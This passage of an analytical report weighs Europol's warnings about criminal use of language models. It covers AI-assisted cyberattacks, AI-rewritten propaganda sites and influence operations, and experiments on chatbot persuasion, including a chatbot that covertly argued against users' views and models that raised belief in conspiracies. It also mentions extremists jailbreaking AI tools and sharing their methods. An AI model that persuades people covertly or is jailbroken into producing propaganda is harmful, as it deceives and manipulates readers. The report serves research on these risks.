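The sceptical studies predate a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks. The Trend Micro series describes the market up to the end of 2025, and the forum data stop in July 2026. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. Trend Micro's researchers came close to predicting the timing in May 2024, when they wrote that disruptive AI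 attacks would probably not become widespread for another 12 to 24 months.

The British centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Europol had warned that skilled offenders would both automate and refine their methods, and the centre's account fits the first warning better. Familiar attacks can still do more damage if there are more of them. An organisation that takes a month to install a security update may have escaped attack when attackers had to look for victims by hand, but it is in more danger when agents search continuously.

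Figures from Japan suggest how large the increase may be. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many, or whether the attackers were beginners or experts. The count may also overstate the number of separate attacks, since one break-in at a shared supplier can lead several organisations to file reports.

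On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The campaigns are too recent for a reliable estimate of the damage.

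## Did AI-written disinformation spread and persuade as warned?

Police data are little help in assessing Europol's last warning, which was about propaganda. Much disinformation is lawful, and governments are behind a good deal of it, so it seldom leads to an arrest or a complaint. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies that catch propagandists using their models, and from researchers who collect propaganda or run experiments.

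Europol warned that LLMs would make propaganda easy to produce in bulk and would help terrorists. It also warned that some readers might trust machine-written text more because it seemed objective to them.

### A Russian-linked site that switched to AI

The best evidence on the production of AI-written disinformation comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that a Russian-linked operation used to spread false stories, many of them about corruption in Ukraine. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. On 20 September, six months after Europol's report, they began rewriting articles with OpenAI's GPT-3. They revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes along with the text, including a note that the article favoured Republicans, as instructed.

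*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after it switched to AI, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during a busy period earlier in the year. The researchers chose that period because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have exaggerated the gain. The site also covered a wider range of topics. Its operators no longer needed sources that already shared their slant, since the model could add the slant to a story from Fox News or translate one from Russian state media.

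The researchers then surveyed 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim, with no significant difference between the two, and readers found the site equally credible. An earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, had also found AI-written propaganda about as persuasive as propaganda written by people.

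Europol's claim about speed and scale fits this case well, although something else at DC Weekly may have changed at the same time. But the researchers counted articles and did not measure how many people read them. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted, and think the many rewritten news articles served mainly to make the site look real.

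### How far do AI-assisted campaigns reach?

Most big propaganda campaigns now seem to use AI. The analytics company Graphika found that all nine campaigns it examined, including some it linked to China and Russia, were increasingly using AI, often with poor results, according to NBC News's *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025). Another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, published 587 pieces of content in eight months, most of them made with AI tools, according to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of India and Taiwan, found that AI helped propagandists mostly by saving effort, translating and evading detection.

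Audiences have usually been small. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in 2024, described five campaigns. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads (Tadepalli, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. In August 2026 OpenAI described a Russian campaign built around a supposed expert community in Israel. The community published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign appeared to have reached "relatively small audiences" (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

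Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got further. In one, Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors. Real news outlets published nearly 100 of these articles under the names of invented journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). This is good evidence that AI-edited propaganda can get past human editors, but it doesn't show how many people read or believed the articles.

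The other operation, which OpenAI called Dark Clark, was Russian and targeted Latin America. OpenAI put it in category 5, the second-highest on the scale and higher than any operation it had disrupted before, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But AI-written text was only a small part of the operation. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. They also used it to fake leaked documents, but much of what their front organisation published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

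OpenAI sees only the campaigns that use its own models, and even their effect can be almost impossible to isolate. In June 2026 it banned accounts, probably from China, used to write social media comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. Americans were already arguing about data centres, so a change in opinion could have had many other causes.

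### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

AI is now more persuasive than human experts in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

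The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political. The AI models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, while talking with AI raised it by 21 pence.

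The models had the advantage because they could deliver more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 90 seconds. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not spot the inaccurate ones.

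*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly worrying result for disinformation. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. However, arguing for the theory had little effect on participants' practice social media posts, which suggests that people who come to believe a false claim don't necessarily spread it. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

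When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Why mass-posted text is different

A persuasive message has to reach people and hold their attention before it can change their minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) calls the first step "receive" and the second "accept". Experiments with paid participants mostly measure acceptance, because the researchers make sure that participants receive the message.

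The lack of a conversation accounts for only part of the difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a single written message. The effect was roughly 10 points for a conversation and 7 for a message, so a post that someone reads carefully could have about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Most people scroll past posts, which is a larger problem for a propagandist than the lack of a conversation.

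One campaign that used a chatbot in the 2026 US midterm elections got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it texted, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to Tadepalli. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would engage at most 340 for that long. If each of them shifted by 13 points, as in the experiments, and nobody else moved, the average shift across all 100,000 would be about 0.04 points.

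In a field experiment in November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested AI persuasion on people who had not set out to argue about politics (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

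The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to debate it. Their result doesn't directly measure the effect of fake articles or social media posts, which can reach people who never bring up politics with a chatbot. But it does show that the effect may be much smaller when people aren't asked to sit through an argument.

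Volume could still matter in ways these experiments miss. People tend to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that propagandists could exploit this by having AI reword one message for many accounts. In Taiwan, people who combat propaganda told Daepp and colleagues that deception was one part of a broader effort to make certain views look more common than they are. Large numbers of fake comments could create that impression even if they don't persuade anyone.

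### Does machine-written text seem more objective?

Europol's idea that readers might trust text because a machine wrote it does not fit how covert campaigns work. DC Weekly and the Iranian operation both published articles under the names of invented journalists, and readers who think a person wrote an article cannot trust it more because a machine did.

Labelling messages as AI-generated seems to offer little protection against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues (2025) in which such labels did not reduce the messages' persuasive effect. But this result does not support Europol's claim, which would require labels to make messages more persuasive.

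The claim has more support when people talk to a chatbot directly. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites Lu and colleagues (2025) as finding that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so resist opposing views less. Still, apparent neutrality can't be the main reason chatbots persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on reducing belief in conspiracy theories, some participants knew from the start that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief still fell by 9 points, a drop not detectably smaller than in the standard conversation. The effect dropped sharply only when the researchers told the AI to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

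### Terrorists' use of AI

Europol's terrorism assessments report growing use of AI, mostly for propaganda. Its *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report* (2025) said that the use of generative AI for propaganda and hate speech had reached "unprecedented levels", especially on the extreme right. Ground News quoted this passage in *Towards Jihadist Pogroms in Europe?* The technology had been widely available for only about two years, so almost any regular use would have been unprecedented.

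In the 2026 edition, Europol writes that extremists used AI to make images, audio and video, including deepfakes and memes, and used chatbots to support recruitment and spread propaganda. Much of the material was "awful but lawful", because most AI tools are trained to refuse illegal requests. Some users tried to jailbreak these tools and shared their methods. Safeguards seem to have limited what extremists produced, but still allowed a large amount of hateful material that police often cannot act on.

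Europol also says that extremists used AI for preliminary research into attacks. It gives no figures, and none of the cases in its chapter on the year's developments mentions AI. In one of them, internet searches led Belgian police to two young men who allegedly tried to make explosives for an attack on a public figure. A chatbot might have answered their questions, but the case shows that would-be attackers still use older sources.

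The attacks were mostly simple. Stabbings accounted for 15 of the 45 attacks in 2025, and lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22 that were completed, nine of them with a blade. A language model adds little to such an attack, though it could play a part earlier by drawing someone towards violence. Europol and national authorities assessed 81,862 online items for links to terrorism in 2025, but the report doesn't include a count of those involving AI, so the total doesn't show how large that part is.
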